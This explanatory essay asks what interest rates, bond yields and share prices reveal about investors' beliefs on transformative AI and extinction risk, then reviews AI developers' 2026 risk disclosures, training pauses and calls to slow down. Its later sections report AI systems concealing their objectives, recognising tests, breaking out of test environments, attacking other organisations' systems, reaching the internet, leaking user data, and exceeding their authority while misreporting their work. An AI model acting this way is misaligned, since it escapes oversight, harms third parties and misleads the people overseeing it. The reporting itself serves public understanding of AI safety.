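- She is impatient. If she would rather have $100 now than anything less than $101 next year, she needs 1% interest.
- Humanity may die out before she can spend the repayment. If the extinction hazard (the yearly probability of this) is 5%, she needs about another 5%.
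- She expects to be richer next year, so an extra dollar will matter less to her then. If her income will grow by 2%, and being 1% richer makes an extra dollar worth 1% less to her, she needs another 2%.

The last effect depends on how fast extra income loses its value. In the example, this factor is 1. If being 1% richer made an extra dollar worth 2% less, it would be 2. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, give a usual range equivalent to 0.5 to 5. Adding the effects together gives:

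real interest rate ≈ impatience + extinction hazard + factor × growth

With impatience of 1%, growth of 2%, a factor of 1 on growth and no extinction hazard, the rate is 3%. A 5% hazard raises it to about 8%. (Multiplying the effects instead of adding them gives 1.01 × 1.02 ÷ 0.95 = 1.084, or 8.4%.) If everyone came to fear a 5% hazard while the rate was still 3%, people would lend less and try to borrow more, which would push the rate up.

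Explosive growth also raises real interest rates. Chow and colleagues use growth of 30% a year as their benchmark for AI that transforms the economy and stays under human control. Increasing growth from 2% to 30% in the formula raises the real rate from 3% to 31%, but real rates in their data never exceeded 5%.

But the rate rises this far only if investors are nearly certain. The table shows what the ten-year rate would be if everyone held the same view about extinction.

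| Chance of extinction within ten years | Yearly hazard | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 10.4% |
| 90% | 20.6% | 29.7% |

In September 2026, an Anthropic scientist publicly put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears*. Even if every investor had put the chance at 10%, the ten-year interest rate would have risen by only about one percentage point.

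A small chance of very fast growth also has little effect on interest rates. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that the economy will grow by 30% a year for the next thirty years, and a 90% chance that it will grow by 2%. The thirty-year interest rate would be 3.4%, compared with 3.0% if they were certain of 2% growth. With 30% growth, investors would be so rich that the repayment of a loan would hardly matter to them, so they judge the loan almost entirely by what the repayment would be worth to them with 2% growth. A 10% chance of extinction within thirty years would raise the rate by the same amount. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect transformative AI soon, but poor evidence that they consider it impossible.

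### The evidence and two readings of low rates

At the end of 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US thirty-year real interest rate was 1.6%. It had averaged 0.7% over the year and had been below zero in March. In autumn 2021, the British government sold a fifty-year bond at a real rate of −2.4%. At that rate, its buyers would lose about 70% of their money's purchasing power over fifty years.

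Chow and colleagues took these rates from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. Using data from the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, they found that higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. Given the US ten-year rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022, a straight line fitted to the data predicts growth of 2.6% a year. The data contain less independent evidence than they seem to, because the periods overlap and the four economies tend to grow together.

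Chow and colleagues also used surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries, and again found higher real rates where forecasters expected faster growth. They attribute the contrary findings of some earlier studies partly to poor estimates of expected inflation, and partly to confusing the short run, when high rates slow an economy, with the long run, when fast growth raises rates.

The evidence that fear of death raises interest rates is weaker, because nobody can measure how the risk of extinction has changed over time. Chow and colleagues rely mainly on studies of individuals. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies found that people who feared nuclear war more during the Cold War saved less, but Chow and colleagues consider the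 research on such disasters severely limited.

They offered two possible explanations for the low rates. Investors might be good at forecasting, in which case transformative AI was unlikely for another 30 to 50 years. Or investors might be badly underestimating AI, in which case anyone who recognised this could borrow cheaply or bet that rates would rise.

Such a bet could be very profitable, because existing bonds lose value when interest rates rise and new bonds pay more. If the real yield on a bond that makes a single payment in thirty years rose from 1.6% to 3.6%, its price would fall by 44%. Someone who had borrowed $1 million of these bonds and sold them could then buy them back for about $560,000. Chow and colleagues estimated that, if investors were wrong, there was easily $1 trillion to be made in US government bonds alone.

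### Why investors might not act on their beliefs

An investor who expects AI to cause extinction can profit before it happens, because a bet on rising interest rates makes money as soon as other investors become frightened, as disaster insurance did for its holders in 2007. But she has to stay solvent until then. If the bet costs her 1% of its size each year and other people take fifteen years to change their minds, she will have lost 15% before she gains anything. A bet on explosive growth would pay out when she and everyone else are already rich, so the extra money would matter less to her.

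Professional investors may also have no reason to look for this trade, since clients don't pay advisers to estimate the chance of the world ending. But some rich people and hedge-fund managers invest their own money and need nobody's approval. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast interview, Halperin notes that people in San Francisco are betting tens of billions of dollars and their own careers on rapid change. Much of that money goes into building AI, though, and someone who expects AI to produce enormous growth will probably find AI shares more tempting than a bet against government bonds.

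A third objection is that few people can change their spending enough to move interest rates. In the simplest version of the model, a family plans for all its future generations. If it earned $60,000 and came to fear a 5% chance of catastrophe each year while the interest rate stayed at 3%, it would want to spend $360,000 this year, but no bank would lend it the extra $300,000. A family with the same income that normally saves $6,000 a year could stop saving, but that would raise its spending by only about 11%.

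In response to a similar point about inequality, Chow and colleagues argue that prices roughly reflect the average view of investors weighted by their wealth, so rich investors' views matter most. This answers the objection only if rich people share the fear. If people with 2% of all wealth feared a 5% yearly risk and nobody else feared any, the weighted average would be 0.1%. The interest rate would rise by about 0.1 percentage points, too little to distinguish from ordinary daily movements.

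### When fast growth does not raise interest rates

Even if everyone expects AI to speed up growth, interest rates may not rise, because growth may be so uncertain that people save more as a precaution. With a factor of 1, the formula subtracts half the variance of growth to account for this. Suppose expected growth rises from 2% to 4% and the standard deviation of growth rises to 20 percentage points. The extra growth adds two points to the interest rate, and the uncertainty subtracts about two (½ × 0.2² = 0.02).

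The effect of growth on interest rates also depends on the kind of growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is "not really one thing". If AI lets people buy more of what they already own, an extra dollar soon loses its value to them. But if it invents treatments that add decades to their lives, they may want money as much as ever. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could cancel the effect of growth on rates, and that growth would have no effect if people cared only about being richer than their neighbours and everybody's income rose together.

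The benefits may also go to people who don't buy safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors expect from shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Under the formula, buyers of safe bonds who expect AI to cut their own incomes by 2% a year will lend at 1% − 2% = −1%, however fast the rest of the economy grows.

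Chow and colleagues doubt that inequality would matter this much. They argue that the whole economy couldn't grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting. This argument is less convincing for the 11% growth in Maresca's model, where many workers could plausibly lose out.

These exceptions all concern growth. In every model that Chow and colleagues survey, a higher risk of extinction still raises interest rates, unless both households and financial investors fail to anticipate it.

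### Bond yields around AI model releases

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so it helps to look at how rates change when news about AI arrives. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They looked at both ordinary and inflation-linked bonds because neither is directly connected to AI.

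Bond yields fell around the AI model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Much of the fall came before the releases, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried the models. On some bonds, it began ten to fifteen trading days beforehand.

They used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, to find out which releases were good news. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier.

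They then checked in two ways whether this could be chance. They repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. They also kept the real release dates but shifted the bond data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. The table gives the probability of seeing changes at least this large if releases had no effect on yields, adjusted for the number of bonds tested.

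| Releases | Trading days before and after | Random dates | Shifted bond data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 3.9% | 8.0% |
| All 30 | 30 | 13.2% | 15.0% |
| Forecast moved earlier (17) | 15 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Forecast moved earlier (17) | 30 | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| Forecast moved later (13) | 15 | 97.6% | 100% |
| Forecast moved later (13) | 30 | 74.4% | 100% |

The result is fairly strong over the shorter period and weak over the longer one. It doesn't depend on any single release, including those that came days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, but removing certain pairs or trios of releases makes it statistically insignificant. More than half of the releases were in 2025, when they came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

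It is also surprising that yields fell, because in the simple model faster AI progress should raise them. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that an average release would have had to lower investors' expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lower the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or a world so rich that money no longer matters) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.9%. The thirty-year real rate at the end of 2022 was only 1.6%, so it is hard to believe that it already reflected a chance that high.

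Andrews and Farboodi also compared ordinary and inflation-linked bonds due on the same date. If investors had changed only their estimate of the chance of extinction, both prices should have risen or fallen by the same proportion, because extinction would make both bonds worthless. But the ratio of the prices changed, so the chance of extinction cannot be the whole explanation.

They consider several other explanations. Bond buyers may expect AI to hurt them, as in Maresca's model. AI may enrich wealthy people who save much of what they gain, which would increase the supply of lending. Faster growth could also make the US government more likely to repay its debts, but the price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases.

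Andrews and Farboodi define transformative AI as AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards or existential risk, and conclude that investors take the possibility of it seriously. Their study suggests that some investors change how they value bonds when AI progresses faster than expected. It doesn't show that these investors fear extinction, since that fear should have raised yields. Oddly, the share price of Nvidia, whose chips several of these developers use, showed no clear pattern around the same releases. One might have expected investors who had just learned that AI was progressing faster to buy Nvidia shares first.

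### The high yields of 2026

On 31 March 2026, Halperin put the US thirty-year real interest rate at 2.75%, up 1.15 percentage points from the end of 2022. This was the highest in 20 to 25 years, but still within the historical range.

If fear of extinction caused the whole increase, investors had come to see a 29% chance of extinction within thirty years. If expected growth caused it, they had raised their forecast from, say, 2% to a little over 3% a year. Or neither belief had changed, and the rate rose for reasons that have little to do with transformative AI:

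- **Deficits:** A government that borrows more has to sell more bonds, and it may have to offer a higher rate to attract buyers.
- **Inflation:** Lenders want higher yields on ordinary bonds to make up for rising prices. Real yields can rise as well if the central bank raises its own interest rate to bring inflation down.
- **Energy prices:** Dearer oil and gas add to inflation, so they can keep the central bank's rate high. The interviewer pointed to large supply shocks from the war in the Middle East.

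Halperin estimates that long-term interest rates have risen by about 3.5 percentage points since the pandemic, and thinks central banks' fight against inflation probably explains most of the rise. He also thinks AI companies' borrowing is probably raising rates already, and gives the example of a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion. Such borrowing can raise rates even if nobody expects AI to transform the economy, because a company that borrows to build a profitable data centre adds to the demand for loans just as one building a railway would.

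Inflation-linked bonds remove most of the effect of expected inflation, but their yields don't separate the effects of government borrowing, spending on data centres and investors' fears. Halperin therefore uses rates only to reject the most extreme forecasts. He thinks growth of 10% or 30% a year would raise rates unmistakably, but that the effect of 5% growth would be hard to detect. If investors saw a one-in-three chance that growth would be 5% instead of 2%, the thirty-year rate in the simple model would rise by only about 0.7 percentage points, and a larger deficit could easily cause the same rise.

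### Why share prices reveal little about extinction

A share is a claim on a company's future profits. If the company's payments to shareholders grow at a constant rate, a share is worth next year's payment divided by the difference between the return investors require and that growth rate. A share that will pay $10 next year, with payments growing by 5% a year and a required return of 10%, is worth $10 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05) = $200.

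A 1% yearly risk of extinction raises the required return to 11%, which lowers the price to $167. But if investors also expect payments to grow by 6% a year, the price returns to $200. Someone who saw only the unchanged price could not tell that investors had become both more hopeful about growth and more afraid of extinction.

Even the prospect of prosperity from AI has an uncertain effect on share prices, because faster growth raises interest rates as well as profits. Suppose AI adds two percentage points to growth and, with a factor of 2, four to the required return. The share is then worth $10 ÷ (0.14 − 0.07) = $143, down from $200. Chow and colleagues chose to study interest rates partly because extinction and prosperity both push them up, but can push share prices in opposite directions.

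Fear of extinction should most reduce the share prices of companies whose profits lie far in the future. If investors require a 12% annual return from an AI company growing by 10% a year, a 1% annual chance of extinction lowers its value by a third. If they require 8% from a supermarket chain growing by 2% a year, the same risk lowers its value by only 14%. A high price for a fast-growing AI company is therefore some evidence that its buyers don't expect the world to end within a few years. It is very weak evidence of whether they see a 1% or a 10% chance over several decades, because small changes in expected growth can offset the difference.

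Share prices are more useful for judging damage that only one company would suffer than for judging the risk of extinction. If investors think a cyberattack could ruin an AI developer, they can sell its shares and buy a supermarket's. Switching investments wouldn't protect them from extinction, because every share and bond would be worthless.

### The sale of Anthropic's shares

Anthropic warned investors of existential risk in its filing of 26 October (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also asked them not to see their investment in "purely transactional terms" (The Irish Times, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing*). Three and a half weeks after the filing, investors ordered about six times as many shares as Anthropic was selling.

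Anthropic first planned to charge between $70 and $78 a share. It raised the price to $83 and sold 980 million shares. The table uses figures from The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The company's value includes shares that Anthropic may still have to issue, for example to employees.

| | Price per share | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
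| Estimate by PitchBook, a research firm | $79 | $1.42 trillion |
| Offer price | $83 | about $1.5 trillion |
| First trade on 19 November | $111.50 | about $2 trillion |
| Close on 19 November | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion |

Anthropic's shares fell 13% between the first trade and the close, on a day when the S&P 500 fell by about 2%, but they still closed 17% above the offer price. The company raised $107.3 billion in total, including $26 billion from a private sale to companies such as Nvidia and Google.

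The warning did not prevent the sale, but nobody can measure how much it lowered the price, because Anthropic's shares had no public market price before the warning. Investors had also already heard most of what it contained, since Anthropic employees had talked publicly about human extinction in September.

The first day's prices also depended on how few shares were available. About half of the institutions that applied received none. Lukas Muehlbauer, an analyst at the research firm IPOX, said in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) that some buyers may simply have wanted a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. Index funds have to buy the shares whatever their managers think about extinction risk, and another firm, Intropic, estimated that these funds would buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year.

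### What investors say about doom

Analysts mostly discussed Anthropic as they would any fast-growing company. In Business Standard's *Anthropic makes a $1.8 trillion debut*, Malik Ahmed Khan of the research firm Morningstar said its returns would depend on winning more business customers, improving its models and turning them into useful products. Bill Gunderson, a partner at GCG Advisory Partners, called it "a one-trick pony" that had to become profitable soon. Other analysts discussed the company's nearly $900 billion of computing commitments and local opposition to new data centres.

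Some investors did mention the danger. In NDTV's *IPO-Bound Anthropic Warns Of 'Existential Risks To Humanity'*, a brokerage founder listed the possible end of the human race alongside Anthropic's financial losses. Serena Lim, an analyst at Phillip Securities Research, told The Straits Times that investors might want a higher return from AI companies for a while because of misuse, cyberattacks and regulation. James Ooi of Tiger Brokers thought the disclosures would help in the long run because they showed that managers knew about the risks.

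Investors may be calm because they don't believe the warnings, or because they haven't considered them. Clark Center Forum notes that cynics can see why AI companies might exaggerate the power of their technology before selling shares. The clearest statement from an analyst, however, suggests the second explanation. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. Sarma answered "No", and said that whether a company might end civilisation did not usually come up in meetings.

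Investors could also believe the warnings and still see no reason to act on them, because no choice of investment would protect them. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction. If humanity survives, she expects Anthropic's shares to double and an ordinary fund to rise by half. For each dollar invested, she expects 0.9 × $2 = $1.80 from Anthropic and 0.9 × $1.50 = $1.35 from the fund. The ratio between these returns would be the same if the chance of extinction were zero, so Anthropic is the better investment either way. If she invests $10,000, her purchase also hardly affects the danger, since that is about a ten-millionth of what Anthropic raised.

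Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, seems to think this way. He told Peck that he worried far less about AI ending humanity than about operational or security failures that would cost money. He compared them to the faulty update that wiped out much of the market value of CrowdStrike, a security company. An investor can avoid that kind of loss by selling in time or owning less of the company.

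Some investors may even treat danger as a reason to buy. Mandeep Singh, who leads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Peck that if models are powerful enough to threaten humanity, companies and governments will have to spend money on AI to defend themselves. If an investor learns that a developer's models carry a 10% risk of extinction but will also earn twice the profits she expected, the shares become worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 times as much to her, even though she fully believes the warning.

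These explanations can each be true of different people. The investor Paul Kedrosky said that investors were "all over the map", and that some feared the talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in the company. Those investors were worried about their share of the profits, which they could lose even if humanity survived.

If the evidence of danger became stronger, investors' reactions would depend on which explanation is right. Those who disbelieve the warnings might change their minds and sell. Those who see no way to protect themselves would have little reason to sell, and those who take danger as a sign of power might buy more. Unless disbelief is the main explanation, a developer can't rely on a falling share price to warn it that its technology has become too dangerous.

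## What developers have disclosed and what they have done

If a falling share price won't restrain a developer, its managers have to. Their disclosures to investors show which dangers they know about, and their decisions on training, releases and spending show how much money they will give up to avoid those dangers.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must first file an S-1, a registration statement that includes its prospectus and a list of the risks it faces. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose an existential risk if companies developed or ran it without enough safeguards and oversight. It said the danger was greatest if people misused it, turned it into a weapon or let it act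 with a high degree of autonomy. But autonomy is a large part of what Anthropic hopes to sell, since the "Powerful AI" in its prospectus would work for weeks with little human help.

Anthropic also described how it could lose control of its own research. Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research, Nolan reports. If a model's aims differed from those its developers intended, it could weaken that research or introduce faults into the training of later models. Anthropic told investors that such faults could be hard to find and fix, according to CBS News. It also warned that AI might advance too fast for the company to evaluate and safeguard new models.

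The company said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives. It said this might reduce its ability to measure their alignment (how well their aims match their developers' intentions). In a September draft of the prospectus, it called models' awareness of being tested "a significant limitation", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Fortune (2025) had already reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognising a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment, especially when the scenarios were strange. Anthropic still judged the model safe, but said it urgently needed more realistic tests.

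How much this matters depends on which tests a model recognises. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests, 20 of which would make the model misbehave if it didn't recognise them as tests. The model recognises 130 of the 1,000 and behaves well in those. If the 130 are a random sample, the testers still see about 17 of the 20 failures. But dangerous scenarios often look strange, so the 130 could include all 20, and the testers would then see no failures.

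The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) that this reasoning is circular, because test results are trustworthy only if the model can't or won't deceive its testers, which is one of the things the tests are meant to establish. Developers must also run a model to test it, so a dangerous model could do harm before they finish. This happened on a small scale in 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments.

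Anthropic told investors that deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is a judgment call, and that it might fail to identify capabilities it ought to restrict, according to NDTV Profit. It also warned that other developers might not take similar precautions. A serious accident at any of them could bring a public backlash and strict new rules that would hurt Anthropic's business too, so the company has a commercial reason to want its rivals to be careful.

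Anthropic wrote only briefly about the cost of safety in the September draft and gave no figure for its spending. It called the work "resource-intensive", said the returns were unclear, and explained that safety competes with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. This fits the externality argument well, since most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe would go to people outside the company.

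### What the other developers have said

SpaceX, which owns xAI, also published a prospectus in 2026. Risk factors took up 38 of its 277 pages (14%), compared with 93 of 335 pages (28%) in Anthropic's. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk factors ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta when it went public. But those of Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, ran to 50,400 words, and few people consider quantum computers an existential risk. Length mostly reflects how cautious a company's lawyers are, so Anthropic's explicit mention of existential risk is more informative than its page count.

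In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that Anthropic said little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. The omission follows from the purpose of an S-1, in which US law requires companies to warn investors about how they could lose money. An accident that would kill strangers but leave the company solvent belongs in the document only to the extent that it would lower the share price.

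OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so the public has to rely on what its executives say. In 2023, Altman described the worst case for advanced AI as "lights out for all of us". In September 2026, he said that even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade was unacceptable, and that OpenAI would not go public that year because of safety concerns. Hassabis of Google, Altman and Amodei all signed a public statement on extinction risk in May 2023. Häggström concludes that the leaders of these companies obviously know about the risk.

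Zuckerberg has expressed less worry in public. In September 2026, after several other executives had called for a slower pace, he implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Critics suspect that AI companies talk about catastrophe because it makes their products sound powerful and their managers sound responsible. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic emphasises safety to attract business customers, and its founders' letter to investors presents the company as a way to gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the calls for caution seemed meant to win over investors before the planned share sales. Hindustan Times reported that he also thought the largest developers could use their reputation for safety to build "a wall or a moat" against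 smaller rivals.

Risk disclosures in a prospectus carry legal liability. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argued before the filing that Anthropic had been able to discuss extinction for years with little consequence, but that a prospectus would change this. Under US law, investors can sue if a registration statement misstates or omits an important fact. Broadly, they can recover the fall in the value of their shares below the offer price. Anthropic's public offering was worth about $81 billion, so if an accident it had failed to warn about reduced the value of those shares by 30%, investors could claim about $24 billion. Even a 1% chance of losing such a case would be an expected cost of $240 million, while adding a warning costs almost nothing.

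This liability discourages a company from hiding a danger more than from exaggerating one. A lawyer who thought extinction absurdly unlikely might still advise disclosing the risk, particularly after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. We therefore can't infer from the filing how likely Anthropic's managers think a catastrophe is. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also states that the US securities regulator has not judged the document's accuracy or adequacy.

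However, if a model later causes a disaster, victims could use the warnings in Anthropic's S-1 to show that the company had foreseen it, which would help them argue negligence. State of AI also doubts that anyone planned Hubinger's remarks as publicity. He said that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and no bank preparing a huge share sale would want its client's staff to say that.

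The wording of Anthropic's filing counts against the simplest version of the marketing theory. Anthropic would presumably have emphasised extinction if it were using it to excite investors, but thezvi found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most alignment problems as routine, and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. State of AI had predicted that lawyers would describe catastrophe in terms of regulation, reputation and lawsuits. They largely did, although they kept the explicit reference to humanity.

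Anthropic's managers may sincerely believe their warnings about AI and also benefit commercially from making them. Cases where acting on those warnings would cost them money are better evidence of how much the danger matters to them.

### How a company can know of a danger and carry on

Häggström offers four explanations for why developers continue despite knowing the risk, though he admits that guessing at other people's psychology is fraught. They may think that somebody else will build the technology if they don't, or that humanity will be safer if their own company builds it first. They may be overconfident that they can solve alignment in time. They also have short-term commercial reasons to continue. He thinks all four contribute and none excuses the risk.

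The belief that one's own company should be the first to build transformative AI has also led people to found competing companies. In Häggström's account, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar aim but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI then distrusted OpenAI. Each group may have made its own company safer than the alternatives while adding another competitor to the race.

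The people who start such companies are also unrepresentative, even of experts. Suppose ten people could each found an AI company, and the danger is too great to justify it. Each studies the question independently and has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it is worth the risk. A company will exist if even one of them makes this mistake, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

A similar process can change the balance of opinion inside a company. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, half of whom are seriously worried. Each year 20% of the worried employees and 5% of the others leave, and the company hires nobody. After three years, about 256 worried and 429 unworried employees remain, so the worried share has fallen from 50% to 37% although nobody has changed their mind. New hires could reverse this shift or speed it up.

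The evidence for this process at Anthropic is mixed. Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril". Jacob Coxon, who worked on the initial training of models, left in September and accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. But Coxon had joined earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, so the company also attracts worried people. Hubinger shares many of Coxon's fears but has stayed. He considers the risk from current models low and worries mainly about future systems that can improve themselves. Those who stay and those who leave may disagree more about whether Anthropic should build AI than about how dangerous it is.

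Pay makes it easier for researchers to stay at a company whose work they consider dangerous. Suppose a researcher would forfeit $5 million in shares by resigning, and believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe whether she leaves or not. Unless her resignation persuaded others to act, she would lose the money without reducing the risk, so she can fully believe in the danger and still decide to stay. If most of her colleagues reason the same way, the company keeps the staff it needs to continue.

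Managers can also accept a series of small risks without deciding to accept a large one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI their "Faust parameter", and put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each model separately. If every release carried a separate 2% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. Several developers release several models a year, so the industry could reach 35 releases quite soon while every manager kept to the limit. The calculation is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that any release so far carried a risk that large.

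### Pauses, delays and a weaker pledge

In 2026, developers took several decisions that put safety and speed in direct conflict.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause when its safeguards were inadequate | Competition with other developers | No end date |
| August | OpenAI paused some training of its latest models | Its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July | Two weeks |
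| August | OpenAI held back its largest planned training run | The same attack and concern about its models' hacking abilities | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training | Its own agents had broken out of tests | Several weeks for the training |
| By 15 September | Meta delayed a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Unclear |
| By 25 September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | An agent in training had reached the internet | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |
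| Late September | OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authority | GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |

Anthropic's pledge to pause, which came from its Responsible Scaling Policy, was always somewhat conditional. The policy sets out when a model is too dangerous to develop or release. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, explains that the original version only implied a pause, and that Anthropic reserved the right to change its commitments if other developers didn't match them. Even so, one critic said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast". In October 2024, Anthropic replaced some numerical limits with looser descriptions, and SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

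The February 2026 revision went further, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses*. A reasonable argument for this change is that a developer that stops alone may lose its influence without making anyone safer, as the race models predict. But a company with a large lead is under the least pressure to compromise on safety, so the new condition removes the commitment when competition makes it most useful. A significant lead is also probably rare, since three developers released flagship models within ten days in November. itbb observes that Anthropic's valuation was higher at each weakening, but the valuation has risen so steadily that a change in almost any year would have fitted the pattern.

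OpenAI's August pauses are weak evidence of concern about extinction, because a company that cared only about profit could well have done the same. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on models that OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, so it faced possible lawsuits and the loss of customers' trust. If its next model would add $10 billion of revenue a year, a two-week delay would cost about $385 million. Losing 1% of its annualised revenue of about $70 billion would cost more, at $700 million a year.

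Anthropic's August measures fit the same explanation. After its agents entered other organisations' systems, the company halted the cyber evaluations and paused the riskier training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Continuing the tests unchanged would have risked another break-in. The measures were sensible, but they addressed a failure that had already harmed somebody.

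OpenAI gave up more in September. It paused work on its most capable models without setting an end date, and Hindustan Times reported that it abandoned training the model that had reached the internet. Abandoning a partly trained model wastes the money already spent on it. But OpenAI was also in serious public trouble by then. Reuters had counted more than 15 incidents connected with the company in two months, and OpenAI apologised to Australia for breaches of government websites. On the day of the pause, it revealed that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. The pause may have reflected fear of losing control of a future model, fear of regulators, or both.

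Commercial and safety motives also overlap in the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authority and telling users what work it had done. Many people fear that an AI that exceeds its authority could one day escape human control, and customers also dislike an assistant that does things they didn't ask for and reports them badly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months later.

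Meta's delay is the hardest to judge because little is public about how long it lasted or what the company fixed. Zuckerberg mentioned it while arguing that a general slowdown was unnecessary. His argument would be good if individual companies reliably held back unsafe models, but each delay depends on managers noticing the problem and deciding that it is serious enough to justify waiting.

Anthropic made its clearest financial sacrifice over a different issue. It refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but that a divided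 appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or stay away. Refusing may have helped it keep staff and some customers, but a company seeking only profit would probably not have refused. The refusal shows that Anthropic's managers will give up revenue for a principle, but not that they would stop developing a new model, which would cost far more.

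OpenAI's decision not to sell shares in 2026 has more than one plausible explanation too. Altman cited safety, and staying private does spare managers some pressure from shareholders. It also let OpenAI avoid selling to nervous investors and making the disclosures a prospectus requires. Large share sales were still possible, though, as Anthropic completed the largest on record in November.

### The call to slow down

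On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on slowing the development of the most advanced AI. He proposed letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Altman and Musk backed him. According to the news agency ANI, Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. OpenAI representatives said they had discussed a pause with Anthropic and Google.

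Bloomberg reported that Amodei had promised to slow Anthropic's work on the most advanced models. The S-1 was more cautious. thezvi reads this to mean that Anthropic will admit the evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. A company could take that position sincerely because it expects rivals to overtake it, but it could also do so to get credit for proposing an agreement it doesn't expect to happen.

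The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, lost more than $600 billion of value on 14 and 15 September, as traders worried that slower AI progress would mean less spending on chips. This fall weakens the claim that Amodei and Altman called for caution to please investors. Shares recovered partly because both men quickly said that their companies would not invest less, although investment is one of the main things a slowdown might have reduced.

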